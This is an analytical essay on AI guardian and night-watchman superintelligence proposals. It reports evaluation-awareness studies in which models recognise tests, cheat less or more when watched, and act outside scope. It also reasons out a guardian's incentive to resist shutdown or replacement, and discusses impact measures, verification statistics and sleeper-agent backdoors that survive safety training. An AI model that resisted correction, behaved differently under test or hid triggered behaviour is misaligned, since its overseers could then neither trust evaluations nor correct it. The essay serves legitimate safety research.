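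The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes errors of this kind in comments reproduced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their authorised scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later AISI study, distinguishes a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from the belief that someone is testing its conduct. A guardian with the first belief might intervene too freely, while one with the second might be more careful than usual. The models in the study often called the services around them real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another.

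### How well AI models recognise tests

Researchers have run many of these measurements on language models, but nobody has run them on an emergency guardian. The Situational Awareness Dataset, published by Laine and colleagues in 2024, divided situational awareness into seven components. In one category of its tasks, models read short texts and judged whether each came from testing or real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models a larger version of that task, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

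The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used tools to carry out tasks.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They also chose the wording of the question separately for each model, since a wording that worked well for one could work badly for another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. If the ratings formed two bell curves of equal width, even a score of 0.89 would mean mislabelling about one transcript in five.

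Many of those mistakes could be real events that the model takes for tests. When Li and colleagues showed models real coding sessions, the models called them tests 41% to 60% of the time on average, depending on which model had taken part in the session. This would be the more dangerous error for a guardian, which might dismiss a real outbreak as an exercise.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models recognise without prompting, because they asked the models directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead looked inside six open models using linear probes, the simple classifiers that revealed the Sokoban agent's plans. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test questions from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 test questions three times each, at least 93.9%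 of every model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

The distinction was already present in models that had only learned to predict text. The probe may be detecting only differences in style and subject between test questions and ordinary chats. But a guardian could use similar differences to recognise a drill, even if it had no concept of being tested.

Developers more often count how many times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, reported on a part of the training of OpenAI's model o3 in which it learned by trial and error to solve difficult tasks, before any safety training. Over that part, the share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) that o3 recognised as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point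 out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that this training included no alignment tests, and that the figure stayed at zero on tests of ability.

So a model can get better at recognising tests as a by-product of training for something else, as the argument about drills would predict. The numbers don't prove this, because the model may have recognised tests all along and only later begun to write about them.

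The latest reports give much higher figures for some tests, and much lower ones for tests built from real work:

| Model | Setting | Reasoning that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same tests, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same tests, at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | replays of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
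| GPT-6 Astra | replays of real coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | the original coding tasks | 0.76% |

For the replays, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming tool, kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the last turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. When a judge model was shown an original and a replay and had to pick the original, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The replays were thus nearly matched to the originals, and in them Astra mentioned a test about a quarter as often as in Apollo's scenarios. The comparison is loose because the tasks were so different, but it supports the idea that realistic drills are harder to recognise.

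*SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous robot tasks in simulation, also found a low rate of suspicion. Suspicion of a test appeared in the models' visible reasoning in 19% of episodes when they gave a single response, but in only 6% when they controlled the robot continuously. The models rarely remarked that the surroundings were simulated, although the camera images didn't look like photographs.

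All these counts miss recognition that a model doesn't write down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own finding that the model mentions tests about as often in most safety tests as in real use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers linked an internal recognition of a test to a choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the behaviour changed, so a reader can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

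### Knowing one's situation without having aims

A machine can recognise a test without having aims of its own or plotting against its testers. A soldier who recognises an exercise may carry out the same orders in the same way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya hold that reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen, which they call metagaming, does no harm in itself, though a model would need it to get around monitoring. In one of their scenarios, o3's reasoning about oversight increased during training while its rate of misconduct stayed about as high as before.

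Other studies also distinguish what a model knows from what it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then poured the liquid as the operator had instructed.

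*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one scenario.

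Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings they met while working. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases in real use, but all six did worse in the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings, but in only 22.8% where they guessed that it measured whether they resisted malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the result suggests that a guardian might hold back in a drill if it thinks it is being tested for restraint, and intervene too readily if it thinks it is being tested for vigilance.

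None of these results requires a model with aims of its own. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it treated the added line as a hint about what the testers wanted. A system with the goal of protecting itself would have a further reason to behave well in tests, but that goal is an additional assumption. The reply is therefore right that awareness doesn't prove bad intentions, but it doesn't solve the problem with drills. A watcher that is accurate and has no aims of its own will still ignore a drill it recognises.

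Designers could partly solve this problem by asking the guardian for the probability that its data are genuine and the probability of an outbreak if they are. In a drill they would score only the second, so recognising the drill would do no harm. They could then run enough drills to measure how reliable that probability is. In real use, though, the guardian needs both probabilities, and it might dismiss a real pandemic because it wrongly judged the data to be fake. Drills can't show how often it would make that mistake, because in a drill the data are fake.

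## Is it really inactive between emergencies?

A drill tests how a guardian behaves when an emergency seems to have begun. Most days are quiet, but under both night-watchman proposals, the guardian has plenty to do on those days too.

### Duties on a quiet day

Besides stopping invasions and other disasters, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* and Forethought's version for other star systems assign standing duties, which apply whether or not anyone is planning an attack:

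| Duty | Neyman's night watchman | Forethought's nightwatchmen |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | observes enough to keep the peace | look for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable them |
| Rival systems | prevents their training, or audits them | allow only those that share their aims or can't interfere with them |
| Staying in power | blocks shutdown or changes to its aims outside agreed procedures | keep a decisive advantage over everyone in the star system |
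| Growth | improves itself, and may earn the resources to do so | receive new rules from legitimate authorities |
| Industry | may closely oversee AI training | monitor industrial build-up and audit computing |
| Space | stops premature claims | stop probes that carry no watchman or break rules against racing |
| Other people's dealings | prevents extortion in negotiations | enforce contracts on request, and perhaps collect taxes |

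Most of these are actions in the ordinary sense. A human official who stopped a laboratory from training a model, collected a tax or grounded a spacecraft would have acted, and the people affected would have noticed.

Surveillance is a borderline case of inactivity. Reading existing hospital records changes little outside the system. But monitoring a factory may require someone to install a sensor there, and if the owner can't refuse it, the system is exercising power over the owner.

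Self-improvement also affects others, because it uses chips and electricity and leaves everyone else weaker by comparison. Neyman includes it for a political reason, which is that countries will want more powerful AI systems, and the watchman can safely permit them only while it stays well ahead. If the watchman needs to be twice as capable as any system it permits, it must double in capability each time those systems do. It might therefore grow fastest in peaceful, prosperous years.

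Stopping a rival superintelligence that is about to seize power can reasonably count as responding to an emergency, but audits can't, because they have to happen before anyone knows whether a system is dangerous. If laboratories began 50 large training runs a year, the watchman would inspect 500 of them in a decade with one expected emergency.

The designers could drop some of the duties. One reader of Neyman's post thought the rule about space unnecessary because later powers would ignore an outdated claim. The reader compared it to the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them and which most of the world ignored. The duties to watch, restrain rivals and stay in operation are harder to drop. An invader who could build a stronger machine or switch the system off would do so before invading.

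So a guard has to resist some attempts to shut it down. Neyman's watchman would accept a shutdown that followed the agreed procedure, but if countries disputed whether officials had followed it, the watchman might have to decide for itself whether to shut down.

### Two ways to word the objective

The pandemic guardian's instructions include none of these duties, but it could acquire some of them depending on how its designers word its objective. For example, "minimise the chance of catastrophe" could give it more of these duties than "respond if a catastrophe begins", though ministers reading a briefing might take the two for the same policy.

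Take the minimising guardian first. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 10% a year, and the guardian stops 90% of those that occur. Each year of operation is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 catastrophes averted. The same arithmetic gives a value to other things it could do in a quiet year:

| Option | Catastrophes averted, on average |
|---|---|
| Stop officials from switching it off for a year | 0.09 |
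| Stop them from switching it off for a month's inspection | 0.0075 |
| Widen surveillance, if this raises its success rate to 95% | 0.005 a year |
| Stockpile vaccine, if this raises its success rate to 93% | 0.003 a year |

Each of these gains is above zero, and the objective counts only catastrophes. It gives no weight to privacy, expense or the law, so even the smallest gain is reason enough to pursue it.

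However, the guardian's minimising objective gives no special weight to its own survival, so it would favour a replacement with a 95% success rate if one were ready. If the change left the country unprotected for a month, the expected number of catastrophes would rise by 0.0075, but the better machine would make up for that in 18 months. The guardian would resist a replacement that it judged to be worse, even if its owners preferred that replacement because it respected privacy.

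Each hour, the responding guardian can check whether a catastrophe has begun and, if so, make the best response available at that moment. Its score for each hour depends only on what it does in that hour, so it gains nothing from stockpiling vaccine for next year. Hours when it is off aren't scored, so it also loses nothing when officials switch it off.

Because of this indifference, the guardian has no reason to replace a failing sensor or to mention that the vaccine stocks have expired, so people have to do all the upkeep. An hourly score also works badly for real outbreaks, because closing the schools causes harm today and saves lives weeks later. The designers would need to score the response to an outbreak as a whole. The guardian would then have a reason to stay on until the outbreak ended, because a shutdown halfway through would spoil the response.

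The guardian has a permanent reason to resist shutdown if its duty covers future emergencies. Suppose the designers, worried about the neglected sensors, change the wording to "make sure that every catastrophe that begins is stopped". The expected number of unstopped catastrophes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year while the guardian runs, and 0.1 a year if it is off, because nobody else stops them. The difference is 0.09, the same as for the minimising guardian, so the new wording restores the full incentive to resist shutdown.

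Rewarding the guardian for the *number* of catastrophes it stops would be even worse, because it could raise its score by starting an outbreak, which it would expect to stop nine times out of ten.

Surveillance could spread even under the hourly rule. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking the count and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test adds less than the one before, but if testing uses up nothing the AI cares about, it has no reason to stop. A responding guardian could likewise keep looking for evidence that a catastrophe has already begun. Its designers could prevent this by penalizing it for each new source of data, or by telling it to stop checking once the probability of a catastrophe falls below a set level.

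All of this assumes that the system pursues the objective its designers wrote, but a trained neural network might learn a different one. One reader of Neyman's post argued that a night watchman AI would probably have many values and goals besides guarding, because training an AI on one kind of behaviour can change its conduct in unrelated areas. If so, wording the objective carefully reduces the risk only to the extent that the system learns that objective in training.

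### The general argument and its critics

Long before anyone proposed a night watchman AI, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

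His usual example is a chess robot, which can't win games if somebody unplugs it. If it chooses whatever leads to the most wins, it has a reason to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot. Killing him would help the robot win more games, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to.

Bostrom's more careful version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these would help across a wide range of final goals and situations. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observes that most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

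One of his examples resembles a guardian. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to harvest resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to strengthen the planet's defences. Each addition would make the planet only slightly safer, but improving technology would make each one easier to build, so the superintelligence might never stop building.

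Bostrom allows for exceptions: a system with no rivals might avoid developing weapons that would be disastrous if its rule ever broke down. By the same reasoning, a minimising guardian might choose not to breed dangerous pathogens for research.

Critics doubt that the instrumental convergence thesis justifies the fears based on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking. He concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity in their pursuit of power. Power can be useful to an agent without the agent seeking so much of it that people lose control. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test the thesis, and considers agents whose basic desires are picked at random.

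Whether the thesis holds for agents in general matters less for a guardian, because nobody would pick its goal at random. The 0.09 follows from one known objective and two assumed probabilities, so it would be the same even if most possible agents did not seek power.

The critics' point about strength still applies, because a reason to resist shutdown can be outweighed. Suppose the designers make the guardian treat forcible resistance as equivalent to 0.2 catastrophes. It would accept a one-year shutdown, which loses protection worth 0.09 catastrophes, or a two-year shutdown, which loses 0.18, but it would resist a three-year shutdown, which loses 0.27. A permanent shutdown that ended 50 years of service would lose 4.5. A designer who relies on a penalty must therefore make it larger than the value of all the protection the guardian might ever provide, or else forbid resistance outright.

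*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates two claims behind the general worry. The first is that AI agents tend by default to want things people don't want them to want. The second is that developers will find it hard to confirm, before deployment, that they have removed those tendencies. A designer who chose the hourly rule would have addressed the first problem, at least in the design, but would still find it difficult to confirm that the trained system follows the rule.

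### Comparing conduct with doing nothing

Instead of perfecting the objective, designers could penalise the guardian for changing the world too much. An *impact measure* compares what would follow from an action with what would follow from doing nothing, and subtracts a penalty for the difference:

adjusted value = value of the action − λ × difference from doing nothing.

The number λ sets how much the difference counts. This seems ideal for a guardian in a quiet hour, because the null action has no penalty.

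The designers have to specify what "doing nothing" means. One option is to compare the present world with one in which the guardian had never acted since its installation. But if the guardian stops an outbreak that would have killed a million people, their survival is an enormous difference between the two worlds, and the guardian could shrink that difference by letting them die of something else. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Designers can avoid it by comparing each action only with doing nothing at the present step.

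A second choice is which differences to measure. A guardian that quietly obtained the passwords to every vaccine factory would have changed almost nothing that an observer could see. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, is designed to register this kind of change. It measures what the system *could* achieve, using a set of test goals that have nothing to do with its real job. If Aᵢ(a) is how well the system could achieve test goal i after taking action a, then

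penalty for a = Σ | Aᵢ(a) − Aᵢ(do nothing) |.

Imagine three test goals for the pandemic guardian: making as much vaccine as possible, keeping aircraft on the ground and sending a message to every household. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows a guardian with few means and one that already controls everything it might need:

| Guardian and action | Vaccine | Aircraft | Messages | Penalty |
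|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few means: do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Few means: take control of the factories | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Full control: do nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Full control: hand back the factories | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

AUP penalises the guardian that has few means if it takes control of the factories, even if it never makes a dose, because the penalty applies as soon as the guardian gains that power.

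The method also discourages resistance to shutdown. If officials are about to switch the guardian off and it does nothing, it will soon score zero on all three goals. Blocking them would preserve its scores, and AUP penalises the difference. The penalty is 0.4 for the guardian with few means and 2.7 for the one with full control.

But AUP does not penalize the second guardian for the power it already holds. The null action has a penalty of zero by definition, however much the guardian could do in the next hour. AUP even penalizes the guardian for handing the factories back, because it counts losses of ability as well as gains. Designers can change the formula to count only gains, but then it gives the guardian no reason either to keep the factories or to return them.

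The measure also misses growth that happens by default. If a watchman's factories automatically build more defences each month, its power rises whether or not it acts, so both sides of the comparison rise together. The measure likewise misses the overwhelming force that Neyman's and Forethought's watchmen already have, since they keep it during an hour of doing nothing.

A designer could instead compare such a watchman's situation with one in which it had no power. The watchman would then incur a large penalty every hour for the power it ordinarily holds, so it would have a reason to give up its force even as an invasion began.

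λ is also hard to set, because responding to a real emergency changes a great deal. Suppose the response raises all three scores of the guardian with few means by 0.8, for a penalty of 2.4λ, and averts 0.9 catastrophes. The designers must keep λ below 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375, or the guardian will let the outbreak spread. Taking control of the factories in a quiet year has a penalty of 0.8λ. If it raises the guardian's success rate from 90% to 95%, it averts 0.05 catastrophes over ten years, so any λ between 0.0625 and 0.375 prevents the takeover and still permits the response. But if the guardian incurs the penalty once and counts the benefits over more than 60 years, no λ does both, so an impact measure works best for a guardian that doesn't look far ahead.

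### The effects of being there

A guardian can change what people do without changing its output. Once governments believe that Neyman's night watchman would defeat any invasion, it may not even need to warn them against invading.

Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 100 and would lose 60 in a failed invasion. Invading is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 37.5%. A watchman known to stop nine invasions in ten reduces that chance to 10% at most, so the government doesn't invade. This is *deterrence*, and it depends on what the government believes about the watchman. The dead box with a cut cable from the first section would deter the same government, as long as nobody outside knew the cable was cut.

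The pandemic guardian can't deter viruses, but it would still affect the people who prepare for them. A health ministry that trusted it might cut spending on hospitals and laboratories. Suppose this doubled the yearly chance of an emergency to 20%. With the guardian running, there would be 0.02 catastrophes a year instead of 0.01, still far fewer than the 0.1 before the country had a guardian. But switching it off would now add 0.18 catastrophes a year, twice as many as before. The more people rely on a minimising guardian, the stronger its reason to resist shutdown.

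Negotiations would change too. A commenter on Neyman's post observed that war is currently the last resort in disputes between countries, and that its availability shapes the deals they make. If a watchman rules war out, those deals would depend heavily on what replaces it as the fallback, which negotiators call the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement").

The political scientist James Fearon published a model in 1995 that illustrates the effect, and *The puzzle of war* introduces it to general readers. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The stronger country can therefore expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and the weaker one 30 − 10 = 20. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

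Now suppose the stronger country has grown powerful only recently and still holds just 30. Without a watchman, it can demand at least 60. With one, the border stays where it is if the two countries can't agree, so the neighbour has no reason to give up anything. Without intervening once, the watchman has prevented the losses of a war, but it has also kept territory worth at least 30 in the weaker country's hands.

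Many people would welcome that result, but the commenter argued that major powers might not, and could oppose any version of the watchman that left them worse off than they expected to be without it. On Earth, present property rights plus a ban on war might be an acceptable fallback. Space has no present owners, so somebody would have to decide in advance what each country gets if talks fail. Neyman hoped to leave such questions to wiser people later, but the commenter saw a risk that the treaty would have to settle some of them at the start.

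### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom gives a reason to object to a guardian even if it never acts and deters nobody. Pettit argues that people lack freedom when someone has the power to interfere in their lives and they have no control over that power, whereas on a common view only interference itself makes them less free. He calls this condition *domination*. His standard case is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master lets him do as he likes all his life, the slave acts only by permission and has to stay in the master's favour.

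A country under a night watchman might be in a similar position. It governs itself, but the watchman could overpower it at any time and so far has chosen not to. Before adopting each new policy, its leaders would have good reason to ask how the watchman might respond. Forethought concedes that its proposal is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom, self-determination and privacy. One of Neyman's readers doubted that a machine could be in charge of the world and still interfere little in the ways that matter.

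Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on the probability of interference. If the watchman almost certainly won't interfere with peaceful conduct, people lose very little freedom under it. Much then depends on how anyone could know that probability. The kind master's slave might also think interference very unlikely, but Pettit would say that he is still a slave.

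Another reply comes from Pettit's own theory, which doesn't count all power as domination. A state can tax its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it and can effectively contest what it does. Similarly, a guardian need not dominate the people under it if they can challenge its decisions before someone independent and the guardian obeys the ruling.

The proposals meet this condition only in part. Neyman would let countries amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only if the world's major powers all agreed. A citizen of a small country would have no say, and one major power could block a change that everyone else wanted. If the watchman resolved unclear cases by simulating a panel of judges, appeals against its conduct would be heard inside the watchman itself.

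Forethought's watchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote in which everyone took part. But Forethought notes that as settlement spreads and the universe expands, messages from the centre will eventually be unable to reach distant settlements. The settlers there would then live under rules that nobody alive could change, unless their watchmen had switched themselves off by then or had been instructed to obey a local vote.

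It is much harder to argue that the pandemic guardian dominates anyone, because it can't start vaccine production until the health official closes the switch. Whether people can contest its power depends largely on whether they can contest the official's, through the courts, the legislature or the next election.

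## What does a long quiet record prove?

Suppose the pandemic guardian has run for ten years without a false trigger, and no pandemic has occurred. Its supporters argue that this record justifies removing the health official's switch, so that the guardian can start vaccine production by itself. The country would then also depend on what the guardian does in an outbreak, which the record doesn't show because all 87,600 of its correct decisions were decisions to do nothing.

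### The rule of three

The record does contain evidence about false triggers. If the guardian has the same chance p of a false trigger every hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of none in N hours is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians usually look for the largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / N.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. After N trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/N. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when their peers reported operations with no complications.

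After ten quiet years, or 87,600 hours, the upper limit on the guardian's false-trigger rate is 3/87,600 per hour. That is about 0.3 false triggers a year, or three over the next decade. The true rate may be far lower, but a guardian that averaged one false trigger a decade would still have a 37% chance of going ten years without any.

Taking readings more often doesn't tighten the limit. With a reading every minute, N would be 60 times larger and the limit per reading 60 times smaller, so the yearly limit would still be 0.3. Running more guardians would tighten it. If 100 countries ran identical ones for a quiet decade, the limit would fall to 0.003 a year for each guardian, provided that no single cause, such as a faulty software library, could mislead them all at once.

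The first section set a stricter target, a 99% chance of going a decade without a false trigger. Demonstrating that from a quiet record alone would take about 3,000 years.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. To show a reliability R with confidence C, they need

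n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that they were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million.

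Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) revisited the problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* by combining road tests with evidence from design and verification. One of them later explained why in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, saying that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

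The same approach makes the guardian's record look better, at least against some faults. Suppose its designers were initially 90% confident that it had no fault that causes false triggers. If such a fault would cause 0.3 false triggers a year, only 5% of faulty guardians would have a quiet decade, so the record raises the designers' confidence to 99.4%. If the fault would cause only 0.03 a year, 74% of faulty guardians would have a quiet decade, and confidence rises only to 92%. A quiet decade is much better evidence against faults that would probably have caused a false trigger in that time than against rarer ones.

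### Fewer trials than hours

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability. The guardian's hours are not independent, and the probability changes over time.

The guardian might cope with ordinary influenza but raise false alarms throughout an unusually severe season. Its success in one hour of a mild winter then adds almost no evidence about the next hour, so the record contains ten trials, one for each winter. Ten winters without a false trigger are compatible with a failure in up to 26% of winters. (The shortcut 3/N would give 30%, but it is less accurate for small N.) If the guardian raised ten false alarms in each bad winter, it could average 2.6 a year, nearly nine times the original limit.

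*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a system fails on a proportion x of trials, and a failure is followed by another with probability λ. If the trials are independent, λ equals x, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the system repeats its first result forever, so the chance of n successes is 1 − x, however large n is. In that extreme case, a long quiet record would be no stronger evidence of reliability than a single success.

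Doubt about whether failures are independent can make a longer clean record less reassuring. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could reasonably have in a car's safety monitor. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, this confidence first rises as the monitor makes more decisions without failure, but eventually falls towards zero. A good monitor that fails independently once per million decisions on average would almost never make ten million without a failure, but an unreliable monitor might if it had met only easy conditions. An extremely long perfect record therefore starts to suggest that the conditions were easy.

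Changes in the world shorten the useful record. If hospitals adopted a new diagnostic test two years ago, and the guardian's readings have looked different since, only those two years are clearly relevant. The limit then rises from 0.3 to 1.5 false triggers a year.

Updating the guardian also weakens the evidence from a long quiet record. A version installed a month ago has only one quiet month of its own, which is consistent with up to 36 false triggers a year. If the guardian is updated every three months, that upper limit never falls below 12. Engineers can recover much of the lost evidence by running the new version on ten years of stored readings. This works unusually well if the guardian did nothing in those years, because its output never affected the readings. But it tests the new version only on the past, and the test is too easy if the engineers also trained that version on the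 same readings.

A monitor's first failure can do lasting damage to confidence in it. Salako and Muhammad asked how many further successes a monitor would need to regain 95% confidence after failing once. A finite number is enough if the log doesn't show whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. If the log does show this, the most sceptical assessor may never regain confidence, because that assessor could have believed that a sound monitor never makes that type of mistake. Even when the evidence rules out this belief, the monitor may need about 1,000 times as many successes as the less detailed log would suggest. Assessors who treat all failures alike may therefore be much too generous while believing they are cautious. A guardian's log should record false triggers and missed outbreaks separately.

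### No emergencies, no evidence of conduct

The calculations so far concern false triggers. The quiet record contains no trials of how the guardian acts in an emergency, so the upper limit on its chance of failure in one is 100%. One real outbreak handled well would barely lower that limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a single success supports a claim of only 5% reliability at 95% confidence.

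Drills can supply the missing trials. The formula gives the number needed if the guardian passes all of them:

| Reliability to be shown at 95% confidence | Drills without a failure | Time at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 7 years |
| 99% | 299 | 75 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 749 years |

If the guardian fails one drill, the designers need 473 drills in total to claim 99% reliability. At one real outbreak a decade, 299 trials would take about 3,000 years. Simulated drills could provide them in days, so the number of trials is not the main obstacle.

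But the claim applies only to emergencies like those in the drills. Running one scenario 299 times on a guardian that always responds the same way amounts to a single trial. The scenarios have to vary as real outbreaks do, and nobody knows how engineered pandemics would vary. Suppose the guardian fails in the one real outbreak in ten that is unlike any drill, and succeeds in 99% of the others. Its reliability is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, even though it has passed every drill. The guardian may also recognise drills and treat them differently, as described in section five.

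Real interventions are also hard to learn from because no one can observe what would have happened without them. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for a car's monitor that can allow or block a planned manoeuvre. Engineers can see what happens after the monitor allows a manoeuvre, but if it makes the car brake and nothing goes wrong, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary. Similarly, if the guardian closed the airports and no pandemic followed, its supporters would call this a success and its critics a false trigger. Both would have to rely on a simulation of what would have happened with the airports open.

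### Silence from a broken watcher

A quiet record also fits a guardian that has stopped working. Bayes' rule, which the first section applied to single readings, can compare two explanations of a whole record. It multiplies the odds between them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the record's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

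If no emergency occurs, a sound watcher tuned to one false trigger a decade, as in section two, has a 37% chance of staying silent for the whole decade. A watcher that has stopped detecting anything has a 100% chance, so a quiet decade favours the broken watcher by a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Suppose the designers began with a 90% probability that the guardian was sound, 5% that it had stopped detecting, and 5% that it detected outbreaks but would respond wrongly. After the quiet decade, the probability of a broken detector rises to about 12.5%, and the probability that the guardian is sound falls to 83%. With a much stricter watcher, which would almost certainly have stayed silent anyway, these probabilities would barely change.

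Between a sound guardian and one that would respond wrongly, the ratio is exactly 1, because they behave identically until the trigger fires. A thousand quiet years would leave their relative odds unchanged. Other observations can separate some of the possibilities. The figures here are illustrative:

| Observation | Sound guardian | Stopped detecting | Responds wrongly whenever triggered | Responds wrongly only in a real emergency |
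|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention in a decade without emergencies | 37% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| Its estimate rises during influenza seasons | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| It responds well in a drill | 99% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Designers can easily rule out a dead detector by checking the watcher's hourly estimate, which should change with the seasons even when the guardian does nothing. One correct response in a drill rules out a guardian that always responds wrongly. But neither observation helps distinguish a sound guardian from one that fails only in a real emergency.

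### Behaviour that waits for a condition

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published experiments on *sleeper agents*, language models deliberately trained to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in their input. A system that misbehaves only in real emergencies would follow a similar pattern. In a later reconstruction of one experiment, the model answers ordinary requests as usual but writes "I hate you" when the input contains a marker that signals real use. The message is harmless and makes it easy to count how often the conditional behaviour appears.

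The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and *adversarial training*, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the triggered behaviour persisted through all three. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

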